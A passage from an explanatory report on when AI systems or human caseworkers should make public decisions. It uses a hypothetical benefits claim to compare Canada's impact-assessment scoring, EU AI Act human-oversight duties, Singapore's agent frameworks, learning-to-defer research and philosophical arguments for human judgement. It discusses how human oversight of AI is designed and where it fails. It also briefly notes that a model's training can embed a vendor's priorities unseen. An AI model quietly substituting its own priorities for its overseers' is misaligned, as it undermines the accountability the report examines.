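The scoring is less closely tied to stakes than the names of the levels suggest. Questions about the impact on people are worth at most 52 points and those about the type of decision 8, while questions about data are worth 55. A system with the highest possible score for impact and decision type, and no other points, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36 percent, which puts it in Level II, where the system may decide alone. A real system with such serious effects would almost certainly score points elsewhere, but Canada is scoring the automation project as a whole, so a simple system with clean data can get a lower level than a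 complicated one that makes the same decision.

Safeguards can also lower the level. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 percent from its risk score. The deduction would take a project from 90 risk points (53 percent, Level III) to 76.5 (45 percent, Level II). The department's answers about consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness would have removed the requirement for a final human decision. This is reasonable if the safeguards make serious mistakes less likely or easier to correct. But the deduction is the same whichever safeguards earned the points, and some may do little about the mistake that would hurt someone like Tomas.

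Departments that do not know the answer to a question must also choose the lowest-scoring answer. A department unsure how long a harm would last therefore gets a lower score than one that has found out it would last for years.

Outsiders can at least look for such problems, because departments must publish their completed assessments. In the 2023 version and the 2024 draft, systems at Level II or above also need a review by outside experts, which the department publishes in full or in summary.

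A department can keep more decisions for people than its system's level requires. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) describes how Canada's immigration department rated its triage system for temporary resident visas at Level II. According to the department's assessment, officers still make every refusal and every final decision. The department does not tell them the triage rules or show them the system's analysis, so that neither influences their judgement.

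An office can sort by stakes within a single kind of decision by letting only people issue refusals. A wrong refusal usually hurts an applicant more than a wrong approval does, although a wrong approval may hurt others. The benefits office could let its system grant claims but require a caseworker to decide whenever the system proposed a refusal. Tomas's file would then reach a caseworker, and most successful applicants would get their money without waiting for a person to review their claims.

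### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

In the EU AI Act, the legislature decides which uses count as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so an EU benefits office would not decide the risk level of its own system.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Institutions that use these systems must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, a requirement that *Humans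 in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also describes.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to make each decision. Its strictest provision covers systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. A benefits office could meet Article 14 with exception handling, as long as caseworkers understood the system and could reverse its decisions. Canada's rule for Levels III and IV is stricter in this respect because a person must make the final decision.

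The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as assessing benefits claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

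The European Data Protection Supervisor gives EU institutions similar advice. Its checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026) calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where automated decisions are likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches where the risk is lower. This leaves each institution more room for judgement than Canada's score ranges do, and gives outsiders less to check that judgement against.

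### Probability and severity in Singapore

Singapore's frameworks are guidance for organisations, not law. The general framework from 2020 bases the degree of human involvement on the probability and severity of harm. This report refers to severity as stakes. Including probability accounts for the chance of error, which a rule based on stakes alone leaves out.

A grid that rates the likelihood and severity of a mistake separately preserves differences that are lost when the two are multiplied. A one in ten chance of losing £20 and a one in 1,000 chance of losing £2,000 both have an expected loss of £2. The benefits office might still treat them differently, because a claimant can absorb the loss of £20 but may be evicted over £2,000. With a grid, the office can require a person to decide cases where mistakes are rare but severe, and let the system handle those where mistakes are frequent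 but minor.

IMDA keeps both dimensions in version 1.5 of its framework for AI agents, published in May 2026, and lists the factors that affect each. The impact of a mistake depends on how much error the field can tolerate and how critical the agent's work is. It also depends on whether the agent can access sensitive data or outside systems, how wide a range of actions it can take, whether it can change records or only read them, and how easily someone can reverse the changes. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it, but an email to someone outside the organisation is harder to take back. Changes may also be hard to reverse when they create further obligations, such as those under a contract.

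The likelihood of a mistake rises with the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to outside systems that might carry an attack, and the agent's autonomy. It can also be higher when an outside supplier provides the agent, since the organisation may see and control less of what the agent does.

Because this list includes autonomy, the office has to assess a decision together with a proposed arrangement, rather than choose the arrangement afterwards. An agent that plans its own steps carries more risk than one that follows a fixed procedure, even when both work on the same claim. If the arrangement changes, the office has to assess the decision again.

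The list also offers an alternative to adding a person, which is to limit the agent's access. If the agent can read the payments database but not write to it, it cannot end a payment, so nobody has to watch for that mistake. IMDA adds that some tasks suit ordinary software with fixed rules better than an agent. It gives no formula for turning the factors into tiers, so two careful offices could use the same list and reach different arrangements.

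### Ticket tiers at Dayos

One of the companies in IMDA's framework, Dayos, did turn such an assessment into tiers. It built an AI agent to handle its internal IT requests, or tickets. The agent reads each ticket, judges its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. Before switching it on, Dayos scored every type of ticket on three questions:

- How bad is it if the agent gets this wrong?
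- Can someone undo the action?
- Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores placed each type of ticket in one of three tiers. **Tier 1** holds 60 percent of tickets, including password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes solutions, which the employee who sent the ticket confirms or objects to, until the problem is solved without an engineer. A designated reviewer checks a cross-section of these tickets biweekly, using the agent's record of its classification and confidence for each one. This is audit after action, as this report uses the term, but the employee can also object first.

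**Tier 2** makes up 30 percent and includes failed connections between programs and changes to the company's chart of accounts. The agent checks logs, queries the connected systems, identifies the probable cause and proposes a fix. A qualified engineer must approve the fix before the agent carries it out. IMDA separately recommends monitoring override rates and response times to see whether such approvals still work.

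**Tier 3** holds the remaining 10 percent, including permission changes, the deployment of new software, and the security changes mentioned earlier. Dayos has people handle all of these without the agent's help. It plans to reconsider some of them as safeguards improve, so the restriction reflects its view of current technology rather than a belief that people must always make these decisions.

Sorting tickets into tiers gives engineers more time for each ticket they review. Suppose Dayos had 1,000 tickets and 4,000 minutes of engineers' time. If the engineers reviewed every ticket, they would have four minutes for each. With these shares, they would review only the 400 tickets in Tiers 2 and 3 and have ten minutes for each.

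All the figures come from Dayos, which reports that it retired its previous ticketing product in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence costs. Those savings do not show whether the tiers prevented serious mistakes, and the case study gives no error rates for any tier. The case study therefore shows that a company can run such a scheme, but not that the scheme leads to better decisions than another would.

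A benefits office would need to take care with the third question, which concerns the reviewer rather than the harm. IMDA does not explain how Dayos combined it with the other two. If nobody can realistically review an action, one office might conclude that the agent should act alone, and another that the agent should not act at all. For grave decisions, only the second conclusion fits the case for sorting by stakes.

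The other detail is that Dayos treats all Tier 1 actions as reversible, so that the company can correct errors without lasting damage. But if the agent gives a new password to an impostor, the company can reset the password again but can't undo what the impostor has already read. A benefits office should likewise consider the harm a mistake could do before the office corrects it, as well as whether it can change the record back.

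### When a costly decision can still go to the machine

Canada's scheme and the Dayos tiers mostly move decisions towards people as the harm grows. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing by Sebastian, Weill, Haskamp and vom Brocke of MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) and partner institutions, sorts decisions by ambiguity as well as risk. A decision has low ambiguity when the data clearly determines the answer, and high ambiguity when several answers are reasonable. Combining ambiguity with risk gives four types of decision. The briefing's examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents.

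| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | **Routine:** automate, with a person watching for patterns. Example: selecting customers for a marketing campaign | **Consequential:** let AI act within strict limits, with people handling exceptions. Example: upgrading a customer's plan |
| **High ambiguity** | **Exploratory:** AI produces options and people choose. Example: ideas for a campaign | **Strategic:** people lead and AI supports them. Example: balancing demand and capacity in the network |

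A pure stakes rule would fill only the upper right cell differently. MIT CISR explains the difference by dividing a decision into framing (defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success), acting and learning from the result. When the right answer is clear, people can do the framing in advance. They can set limits, test the system against known answers and recognise mistakes. One NZ's leaders required that the company never get a price wrong for a customer, and used that condition to decide which customer interactions could run without a person. The company tries new AI agents on small groups of customers before using them more widely. Its agents now resolve more than 60 percent of the questions in its customer app. One NZ judged that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving the results.

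People cannot delegate an ambiguous decision to an AI system on the same terms, because they have not settled what the right answer is. One NZ has fifteen AI agents analysing network data, but a decision about power use requires weighing reliability and customer experience against cost. No test set contains the correct trade-off, so someone has to choose one and be accountable for it.

The benefits office has both kinds of decision. The question of whether Tomas's average earnings are below £1,000 has one right answer, and a mistake could leave him without his income. The office could test the system on a thousand old files and make it refer any payslip with an unusual entry. The question of whether a claimant and her lodger live together as a couple may matter just as much for her income, but two experienced caseworkers could disagree about the same file. The matrix would let the system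 decide the first question within limits and leave the second to a person, whereas Canada's questionnaire could place both at the same level.

Tomas's case also shows how easily an office could misjudge ambiguity. The rule about back pay is clear, but the system still has to find the relevant line on the payslip. The office should therefore ask whether the evidence in the file settles the answer, as well as whether the rule does.

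The matrix also has a problem with reversibility, because it treats reversibility as part of risk. Low-risk decisions have little impact and are reversible, while high-risk ones have significant impact and are often harder to reverse. That leaves no obvious place for a grave mistake that the office can correct within the hour, or a small one that it can never correct. The matrix also defines high risk as financial, operational or reputational damage, which suits a company assessing its own exposure. A public office would have to measure the harm to the claimant instead, because a wrong refusal might do the benefits office almost no harm but leave Tomas unable to pay his rent.

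The evidence for the matrix is modest. The MIT CISR briefing draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law, although the note beneath the matrix gives the number as 29. One NZ approved the material about itself. The briefing describes how some managers think about the problem but does not test whether they are right, because it does not compare companies that divide decisions this way with those that do not.

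One NZ's experience suggests that an office should revisit its tiers when it widens what a system may do. Its marketing teams first used agents to draft campaign content, which people could correct before customers saw it. The teams are now developing campaigns that agents will run from start to finish, adapting them to customers' behaviour. MIT CISR classifies the drafting as low-risk and the autonomous campaigns as high-risk, even though both are marketing.

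## The case for giving each decision to whoever is likelier to be right

On this view, each decision should go to the person or the AI system, whichever is more likely to get it right, because what matters to claimants is that the office makes fewer and smaller mistakes. A woman who loses her income because a tired caseworker misread a payslip is no better off than one who loses it through a software error. An office that reserves its most serious decisions for people assumes that they decide at least as well as the system would, and that may be false.

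The better decider can change from one claim to the next even when the stakes are equal. Suppose Tomas and his neighbour apply for the same payment. The neighbour has earned £850 every month from one employer, and software adds up three identical payslips more reliably than a tired caseworker does. Tomas has a month with back pay, which the system missed and an experienced caseworker would probably look for. A rule based on stakes puts both claims in the same tier, while a rule based on accuracy gives the neighbour's claim to the system and Tomas's to the caseworker.

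### When a referral is worth its cost

Let L be the loss from an error on a particular claim, minus any harm the office can later undo. Let m be the probability that the machine decides the claim wrongly, and h the probability that the human caseworker does. Let c be the burden of having her decide it, including her time and the claimant's wait. The letters h and c had other meanings in the earlier formula for the value of a check.

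If the system decides, the expected cost is L × m. If the caseworker decides, it is L × h + c. The office should therefore refer the claim to her when

L × (m − h) > c

Suppose an error costs £500 and a caseworker's review costs £20. If the system has a 20 percent chance of being wrong about a claim and the caseworker has an 8 percent chance, referring the claim to her saves £60 in expected errors, so it is worth the £20. If the system's chance of error is only 2 percent and hers is still 8 percent, referral adds £30 in expected errors on top of the £20 for the review.

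Stakes still matter under this rule. A caseworker who is one percentage point more accurate than the system justifies her £20 cost when an error costs more than £2,000. But if she is less accurate, higher stakes strengthen the case for letting the system decide the claim. Canada's directive conflicts with the rule here because a person makes the final decision at its upper two levels, even if the system would make fewer mistakes.

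The earlier formula also assumed that a caseworker who checks the system's proposals can only improve them. She can spoil them too. If she corrects a share k of the wrong proposals and overturns a share s of the right ones, then

m − h = m × k − (1 − m) × s

Suppose an AI system gets 2 percent of claims wrong, and a human reviewer corrects 80 percent of its mistakes but overturns 3 percent of its correct proposals. Per 100 claims, she removes 1.6 errors but adds about 2.9, because she reviews 49 correct proposals for every wrong one. Her review leaves claimants worse off overall, raising the error rate from 2 percent to about 3.3 percent.

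### Ten thousand claims

Suppose the office receives 8,000 clear claims and 2,000 unclear ones. The system gets 2 percent of the clear claims and 20 percent of the unclear ones wrong, while caseworkers get 8 percent of both wrong. With these invented figures, the system would make 560 errors if it decided every claim, and caseworkers would make 800. If the system decided the clear claims and caseworkers decided the unclear ones, there would be 320 errors.

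| Who decides | Errors on 8,000 clear claims | Errors on 2,000 unclear claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides all claims | 160 | 400 | 560 |
| Caseworkers decide all claims | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| The system decides clear claims, caseworkers unclear ones | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| The same division, if caseworkers get 25 percent of unclear claims wrong | 160 | 500 | 660 |

An office that compared only the overall error rates, 5.6 percent for the system and 8 percent for its caseworkers, would let the system decide every claim. Referring the 2,000 unclear claims to caseworkers would result in 240 fewer errors than that. At £20 per review, the referrals would cost £40,000, or about £167 for each error avoided. If the office reserved all 10,000 claims for caseworkers because losing an income is serious, it would make 480 more errors than with referral.

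Referral can also increase errors, as the last row shows. A claim with missing payslips and two addresses may be hard for caseworkers as well as the system. If caseworkers get a quarter of the unclear claims wrong, referring them produces 100 more errors than leaving everything to the system. Referral reduces errors only if caseworkers get fewer than 20 percent of these claims wrong.

The system's error rates are the same in the last two rows, so an office that tested only the system could not tell whether referral would prevent 240 errors or cause 100. The software's low confidence in an answer is a good reason to pass the case to a person only if the person would do better.

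### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

Engineers began with a simpler version of this problem, in which a machine may decline to answer. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters, and assigned weights to correct readings, errors and rejections to find the best design. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting a character and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate.

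Under Chow's rule, the penalty is 1 for an error and a fixed amount d for a rejection. The machine answers only if it gives its best answer a probability above 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes-or-no question with d = 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80 percent, answers no if it is below 20 percent, and rejects the case otherwise. It doesn't need a precise probability, since it answers yes at both 88 percent and 96 percent. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that the penalty for a rejection must be larger than the penalty for a correct answer and smaller than the penalty for an error.

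The referral rule becomes Chow's rule if caseworkers are equally accurate on every claim, all reviews cost the same, and all errors cost the same. The office then refers a claim whenever m is greater than h + c/L. If caseworkers get 8 percent of claims wrong, a review costs £20 and an error costs £500, the threshold is 12 percent, so the system decides whenever it is at least 88 percent sure. Chow's d therefore includes the caseworker's error rate as a constant, which is wrong for caseworkers whose accuracy varies from claim to claim.

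Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the constant with the person's expected loss on each case. They called their method learning to defer, because the system learns from examples when to pass a case on. They proved that the older approach is the special case where the person's loss is constant. They give the example of a program that detects melanoma but does badly on a kind without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide despite its uncertainty.

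Madras and colleagues tested the method on the records of criminal defendants and of patients, with a second program standing in for the human decision-maker. In one test, they reversed 30 percent of the stand-in's decisions about part of the population, such as younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the first program. Dividing the cases between the two programs still gave the best results, but only when the first program had learned where the stand-in was reliable. The method can therefore use a pattern in someone's mistakes, but no judge or doctor took part, so the test is not evidence that real judges' and doctors' mistakes have such a pattern.

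Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that a system and a person together make the fewest errors if the system defers whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the system's best answer. Their framework also allows for a penalty for consulting the person, which gives the referral rule above. They argued that the system should learn to decide and to defer at the same time, so that when data is limited it can concentrate on the cases the person handles badly instead of learning to handle every case moderately well.

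They tried this on photographs that fifty online workers had each labelled, and simulated an average person by drawing from those labels. The simulated person was right about 95.2 percent of the time. Their jointly trained system labelled about 52 percent of the photographs itself, with 99.2 percent accuracy, and passed the rest to the simulated person. The combined accuracy was 96.3 percent, about one percentage point higher than the person's alone. When they instead trained the system separately and then compared its confidence with the person's, the combined accuracy was 95.1 percent.

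These experiments predate today's AI systems, and their accuracy figures are of historical interest, but researchers still use the method. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), for example, studies large language models that pass cases to experts with limited capacity.

The total number of errors can also fall while one group suffers more of them. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag had a system flag offensive tweets and pass some to a simulated reviewer. Harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged more often than other harmless tweets, by 22.6 percentage points when the system worked alone and by 3 points when the reviewer did. When the system deferred to whichever of the two was more confident, the gap rose to 44.9 points. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not significantly reduce it. A benefits office that adopts referral should therefore count errors separately for different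 groups of claimants.

### What the office needs to measure

The rule requires an estimate of m for each claim, which usually comes from the system's own confidence. This confidence is calibrated if the system gets 90 percent of claims right when it reports 90 percent confidence. Chow assumed that the probabilities were known, but according to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that his rule performs badly when the estimates contain significant errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a different threshold for each possible answer. The benefits office could require more confidence for a refusal than for a grant, but this would not have helped Tomas if the system was almost certain that he earned too much.

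Referral also requires more than calibration on average. Suppose the system in the 10,000-claim example reported a 5.6 percent chance of error on every claim. That would be exactly right on average, but because it is below the caseworkers' 8 percent error rate, the office would refer nothing and make 560 errors instead of 320. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimates used for referral must be fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the system is. The more specialised the person's expertise, the finer the estimates must be, and software that could predict her judgement in such detail might eventually make her unnecessary.

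Assigning decisions is harder when the caseworker knows something that is not in the file. Suppose 2,000 claims look alike to the system, which gets 10 percent of them wrong. A caseworker has interviewed half of the claimants, and gets 2 percent of their claims wrong but 16 percent of the others. Her average error rate is 9 percent, so if reviews cost nothing, the office refers all 2,000 claims to her and she makes 180 errors. Referring only the claims with an interview would have led to 120 errors, 20 by the caseworker and 100 by the system. Nalisnick and colleagues show that better calibration on the information the system already has cannot close this gap. The office could close it by recording in each file whether an interview took place.

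The office could also combine the two deciders' answers with a formula. Nalisnick and colleagues find that a person's extra information causes no difficulty when answers are combined. But a caseworker would have to judge every claim, so the office would save no time. Combining can also count the same evidence twice if both deciders have read the same file. When Nalisnick and colleagues combined an image classifier with photograph labels from 145 people, the best-calibrated version of the classifier never gave the best combined result.

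Estimating h requires a different kind of record. Mozannar and Sontag's method learns from cases for which the office has the file, the person's decision and the right answer. An archive of old claims contains the first two, but usually not an independent check on whether the caseworker was right. The office could have a panel of senior officials decide a sample of claims again with all the documents available. With 200 unclear claims and a true error rate of 8 percent, the estimate would usually fall within about four percentage points of the truth. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish an error rate of 8 percent from one of 25 percent, but not to compare a caseworker at 8 percent with a system at 9 percent.

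Madras and colleagues suggest that the decisions could come from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Pooling makes the data easier to collect, but it conceals differences between individual caseworkers. Their accuracy may also change as they gain experience or tire, which is the subject of *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). The sample should resemble the caseworkers' future workload, because someone who sees only unclear claims may perform differently than she did on a mix of clear and unclear ones.

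Once referral begins, the office sees caseworkers' answers only on the claims it refers. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* has a similar problem, because it has to learn its own accuracy from human feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases. If the benefits office never refers a clear claim, it may not notice that the system has become worse at them. It could send caseworkers a random 1 percent of the clear claims, or 80 of the 8,000. At the error rates in the example, this would cause only about five extra errors, and it would help the office detect a rise in the system's error rate on clear claims from 2 percent to 10.

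The cost of review also depends on the queue. When the queue is short, a referral costs the office £20. After a factory closes and a thousand people apply in a week, each referral also makes everyone behind it wait longer. If that delay raises the full cost to £70, referring an unclear claim costs more than the £60 it saves in expected errors. The office would have to hire more caseworkers or let the system decide claims that it would refer in a quieter week.

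### When authority is a reason to make an effort

The calculation so far assumes that the caseworker's accuracy, h, is fixed, but it may depend on whether the decision is hers. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), model an organisation that can give authority to a person or to an AI system. The system's choices match the organisation's interests more closely. But the person has to make an effort to find out which choice is best, and she has less reason to do so if the system will decide anyway. The organisation may therefore do better by leaving authority with the person, even though she is less accurate.

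This brings back a part of Aghion and Tirole's theory that did not apply to software. Suppose a caseworker must decide whether to call a claimant's employer before she knows whether the system will produce a usable answer. If she has authority over all the unclear claims, she calls the employers and gets 8 percent of the claims wrong. If the office instead gives the system authority over these claims, it produces a usable answer on 80 percent of them and gets 5 percent of those wrong, while she decides the remaining 20 percent.

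If she kept making the calls, the joint error rate would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8, or 5.6 percent. But four calls in five would now make no difference to the outcome, so she stops making any and gets 30 percent of her own claims wrong. The joint rate is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30, or 10 percent. The office's error rate has risen from 8 to 10 percent, even though it moved authority to a decider with an error rate of 5 percent.

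Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school about research by Athey and colleagues, reports that a better AI system can sometimes leave a firm worse off because people put in less effort. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation that needs human effort may rationally invest less in the system's reliability or choose a biased system.

The argument for choosing a biased system is that people work harder when they dislike what will happen if they do nothing. Miller calls this "antagonistic AI". If a hiring manager favours people who resemble him and a system recommends other candidates, he has to read the applications to argue for his own choice. In a benefits office, a system that proposed too many refusals might likewise prompt sympathetic caseworkers to read the files. But some claimants would be wrongly refused when caseworkers were too busy to check, so a public office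 would find this hard to defend.

The model shows that a loss is possible, but not how large it is in practice. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on AI and the design of work and found that only 14 had direct evidence on who holds decision authority. Experiments on people who keep the final say provide evidence on whether they use it well. The office may have other ways to preserve effort, such as checking a sample of each caseworker's investigations or mixing in claims whose answers it already knows. If these work, the office can give the system the decisions it makes better and still have someone ring the employers.

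### When the right answer is hidden or disputed

Critics object that the calculation depends on knowing what counts as an error. Sometimes there is a right answer, but the office doesn't learn it. It discovers a wrongful refusal mainly when the claimant appeals. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, the office sees a tenth of these mistakes, and perhaps a smaller share among people who struggle with forms. A comparison based on successful appeals would then favour whichever decider more often made its mistakes on people who don't appeal.

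Using past decisions as the standard causes a different distortion. If the office treats its caseworkers' decisions as correct, their error rate is zero by definition, and the system is marked wrong whenever it corrects one of their mistakes. The system may also learn their faults, as in Athey's example of software that picks up a hiring manager's bias from his earlier choices. For questions such as Tomas's average earnings, the office can solve both problems by having the panel of senior officials apply the written rule to a random sample of claims, including ones that nobody appealed, though this costs money.

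The office cannot observe some outcomes, however much it spends. If it ends a claimant's payment because it expects her to find work, it can see whether she does, but not what she would have done if the payment had continued. No panel can determine that from her file. The office could estimate the average effect of ending payments by comparing groups of similar claimants whom it had treated differently, but this would not show whether its decision was right in her case.

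Other decisions have no agreed right answer. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, separates prediction, which AI has improved, from judgment, defined as working out the payoff of an action in each possible situation. In the referral rule, m and h measure success at prediction, while L comes from judgment. An office has to choose L before it can use the rule.

The relative weight given to each kind of mistake can determine which decider is better. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 4 claimants in 100 and wrongly pays 2, while caseworkers wrongly refuse 2 and wrongly pay 8. If both mistakes are equally bad, the system is better, with 6 errors against 10. If a wrong refusal is more than three times as bad as a wrong payment, the caseworkers are better, although they make more mistakes. Further testing wouldn't settle whether a wrong refusal is twice or four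 times as bad. Someone with authority over the scheme has to decide that, and can then apply the answer to thousands of claims.

Defenders of the accuracy rule can accept this, because many decisions have a settled aim. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) divide decisions between people and AI partly by how clear the goal is. In one of their two examples, inspecting car parts for faulty paint, they let the system decide because the factory has thousands of labelled examples, each part either passes or fails, and a mistake does little harm. They contrast measurable goals, such as finding the cheapest supplier, with vague ones, such as improving workers' health, where human intuition can help to define the task. Their position paper does not test whether factories that follow it make fewer mistakes.

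The rule cannot assign a decision when officials disagree about the standard itself. Suppose the panel agrees on every fact about a claimant's tenancy and the meals she shares with her lodger, but splits evenly on whether the two live as a couple. Neither the system nor the caseworker then has an error rate on that question. The office can still use the rule for the facts, such as whether both names appear on the lease, but for the conclusion it must either write a clearer test or name who decides.

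If the office does neither and lets the system decide, it may adopt someone else's priorities. Park tested whether models could change a recommendation and also had them rank the interests of different stakeholders. Park found that alignment training shifted the ranking rather than making it neutral. A vendor would then have helped decide how much each kind of mistake matters, and the office's accuracy figures would not show it.

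## The case for keeping some decisions human regardless of accuracy

Suppose the benefits office can now measure accuracy reliably. A panel of senior officials has checked a large sample of decisions to end a payment and found that the AI system gets 2 percent wrong, against 5 percent for caseworkers. Under the accuracy rule, the system should decide. Some lawyers and philosophers would still reserve the decision for a person, because they think the claimant or the public is entitled to more than a correct result.

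*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) describes the opposite view, held by the law professor Eugene Volokh. He would in principle let software replace judges if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' did. Volokh holds that "what matters is the result, not the process", so the software could work in a way no lawyer would recognise, as long as its decisions conformed to the law.

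Tasioulas, a philosopher who doubts this, begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. One hurries from slave to slave and prescribes without explanation. The other treats free citizens, asking about the illness, explaining it and getting the patient's consent before prescribing. Both might choose the right medicine, but only the second treats the patient as someone entitled to a say.

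Four separate arguments support reserving decisions for people, and each covers a different set of decisions.

### Someone must be answerable

Tasioulas argues that the debate about AI judges has focused on results and neglected whether the decision-maker can explain a decision and answer for it. He adds in an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that even a system with better results would not settle this question.

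Answering for a decision can mean two things. A person may be liable for it, which can mean paying, apologising or losing her job. She may also have to give the reasons she acted on and change her mind if they turn out to be bad. Suppose Tomas appeals, and the tribunal asks why the office counted his back pay. A caseworker who made the mistake can say that she missed a line on the third payslip. If the system decided alone, the head of the scheme can accept liability, but she can only reconstruct what the software did.

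The best objection is that an institution can answer for its software without having a person make each decision. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected that argument. The benefits office could likewise accept liability for every refusal, correct its mistakes and compensate claimants.

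This meets the demand for liability, but it meets the demand for reasons only if the software leaves a usable record of them. Whether it does depends on the decision. For Tomas's average earnings, a printed calculation showing £900, £900 and £1,500 would be a better explanation than most caseworkers give. For a decision that a claimant and her lodger live as a couple, a list of weighted factors might not be an explanation at all. Tasioulas himself accepts that such considerations do not rule out AI properly replacing a judge in some contexts.

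### Power entrusted to particular officials

When a legislature gives a senior official the power to end payments, she holds that power on the public's behalf. She may not give it to her brother, even if he would make fewer mistakes. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) defends a version of this argument. It argues that legislators give American agencies wide powers because they trust the agencies' expertise and ability to respond to circumstances. An agency that hands its judgement to software it cannot explain loses that justification for its power.

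Courts applied a similar principle to people long before modern AI. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse such requests unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. An English court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had signed the decision but had in effect let his colleague make it.

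Requiring a human to make a decision can hurt the people the requirement is meant to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. A majority of the court sided with the tax office because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to cancel the interest. This left the taxpayer with less protection than the Air Canada customer, whose airline had to honour its chatbot's mistake.

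Cary Coglianese and David Lehr make the main objection in *Regulating by Robot* (2017). Officials already rely on subordinates and measuring instruments, and the law generally allows it. If an official chooses the software's goal and approves its use, she has exercised her power, and the software is closer to an instrument than to another official. This comparison works well for software that adds up payslips, but less well when the software has to exercise discretion, as it would for the lodger.

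The legislature can also change who holds the power. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 lets the minister's officers, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", make the minister's benefit decisions. Once a statute permits this, an official who uses the computer is not delegating her power without authority. The argument against unauthorised delegation therefore helps settle what an office may do under existing law, but not what the law ought to be.

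American law bars federal agencies from giving certain functions to contractors, however good the contractors' staff are. Under the Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998, a function is "inherently governmental" if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Examples in guidance from 2011 include commanding troops, controlling prosecutions, determining foreign policy and awarding contracts.

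Congress wrote this rule for private firms, so it does not directly cover software that an agency runs itself. But it shows that a government can reserve decisions for officials because of the kind of decision involved, and apply that rule for decades. The definition is nearly circular because it reserves whatever the public interest requires officials to do, so agencies depend on the examples and on a test of whether the function involves discretion that commits the government to a course of action. Ending Tomas's neighbour's payment because she has died would involve little discretion, while deciding whether to prosecute her son for continuing to collect it would involve a great deal.

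### A judgement owed by one person to another

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) argues that someone who faces life in prison, or loses cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who understands what it will mean for her life. This person must "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the decision as her own and facing its consequences for a particular human being. An AI system can reach the same conclusion but cannot do this, so the person affected still loses something even if every human expert agrees with the system.

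Susienka says the missing element is "recognition respect", the respect people owe one another simply as moral agents. She thinks the duty is strongest where a relationship already exists, as between doctor and patient or judge and defendant. She also objects that an AI system judges a person by statistics about others, such as people with the same postcode. That objection applies only to some systems. A program that predicts whether a claimant will find work does rely on data about other people, as caseworkers do when they generalise from past claimants, but a program that adds up Tomas's payslips uses only facts about him.

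Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, make a less demanding claim. They argue that decision-makers owe certain duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using opaque automated systems sometimes violates these duties. They consider this a strong objection to opaque systems, but it applies less to systems that officials can understand.

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) gives another reason for wanting a human judge. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, and the paper argues that this makes judgement a form of self-rule. A machine never risks prison or poverty. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that being able to swap roles makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

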